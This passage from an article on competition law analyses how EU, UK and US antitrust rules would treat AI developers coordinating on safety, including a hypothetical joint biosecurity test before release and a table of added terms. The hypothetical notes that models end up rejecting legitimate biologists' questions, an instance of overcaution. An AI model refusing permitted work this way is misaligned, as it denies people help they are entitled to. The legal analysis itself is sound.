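The Commission already gives informal guidance on "novel or unresolved questions", as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) explains. It issued its first two letters under the current system in July 2025, almost three years after creating it. One concerned a port operator's plan for joint purchases and common technical specifications to speed up the switch to electric container equipment. Such letters are not binding and do not give immunity, according to Paul Hastings' *Is Coordination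 Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?*, so they protect companies about as much as an American business review letter does.

### The debate over AI in 2026

Developers had begun making their case to European officials before Amodei published his September essay. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that leading companies wanted industry-led standards and more coordination on the pace of development. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a race to the bottom.

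The EU's antitrust chief said that competition reduces the risks from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same time, a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Neither position rules out joint testing, but developers should not expect European officials to accept a slowdown just because it might make AI safer.

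Developers cannot treat Britain as a separate, easier place to coordinate either. The EU and the UK signed a competition cooperation agreement in February 2026, which *EU and UK agree to cooperate closely on competition matters* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes as their first devoted entirely to this subject. British courts do not have to follow EU judgments made after 2020, so they could read *Wouters* more broadly than the Court of Justice did in the Super League case, but no developer could safely plan on that.

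### One safety standard under both laws

Suppose six developers with 80% of the market agree not to sell a new model until an independent laboratory confirms that the model refuses to help make biological weapons. The test delays each release by two weeks, and some biologists find that the models now reject legitimate questions.

An American court would probably apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff might struggle to show that a two-week delay does substantial harm. If the plaintiff did show this, the developers would have to argue that hospitals and universities buy more AI when they trust it, because public safety alone would not count as a justification.

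The Commission would first ask whether the standard restricts competition by object. It probably does not, because it sets a minimum and each developer can still add stronger safeguards. The Commission would then have to show an appreciable effect on competition. If it succeeded, the developers could invoke *Wouters* and argue that the test is a necessary and proportionate way to protect the public. The Court of Justice has mostly applied that reasoning to professions and sport, so it might not extend it to companies setting standards for their own products. The developers could also try to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3), with evidence that customers gain enough from the test to make up for the delay and the extra refusals.

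The outcome could change if the developers added other terms.

| Added term | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| No developer may use stronger safeguards than the test requires | Unlikely to survive, since it limits quality | Probably a restriction by object, as in the diesel case |
| All six wait until every member's model has passed | Per se rule possible unless the wait is ancillary to the testing | Probably a restriction by object, and hard to prove indispensable |
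| Cloud companies must refuse models that have not passed | Possible group boycott, especially if the six control access to computing power | High risk, and *Wouters* is unavailable if the object is exclusion |
| Every developer must use a laboratory that small companies cannot afford | An excluded developer must show harm to competition | The same rule for everyone may still discriminate against newcomers |

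British law would probably give similar answers to European law. Since the developers sell the same models in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, they would have to drop any term that one of the three forbids. They would also need evidence to show an American court that the basic test helps them compete for customers, and a European court that it protects the public without restricting competition more than necessary.
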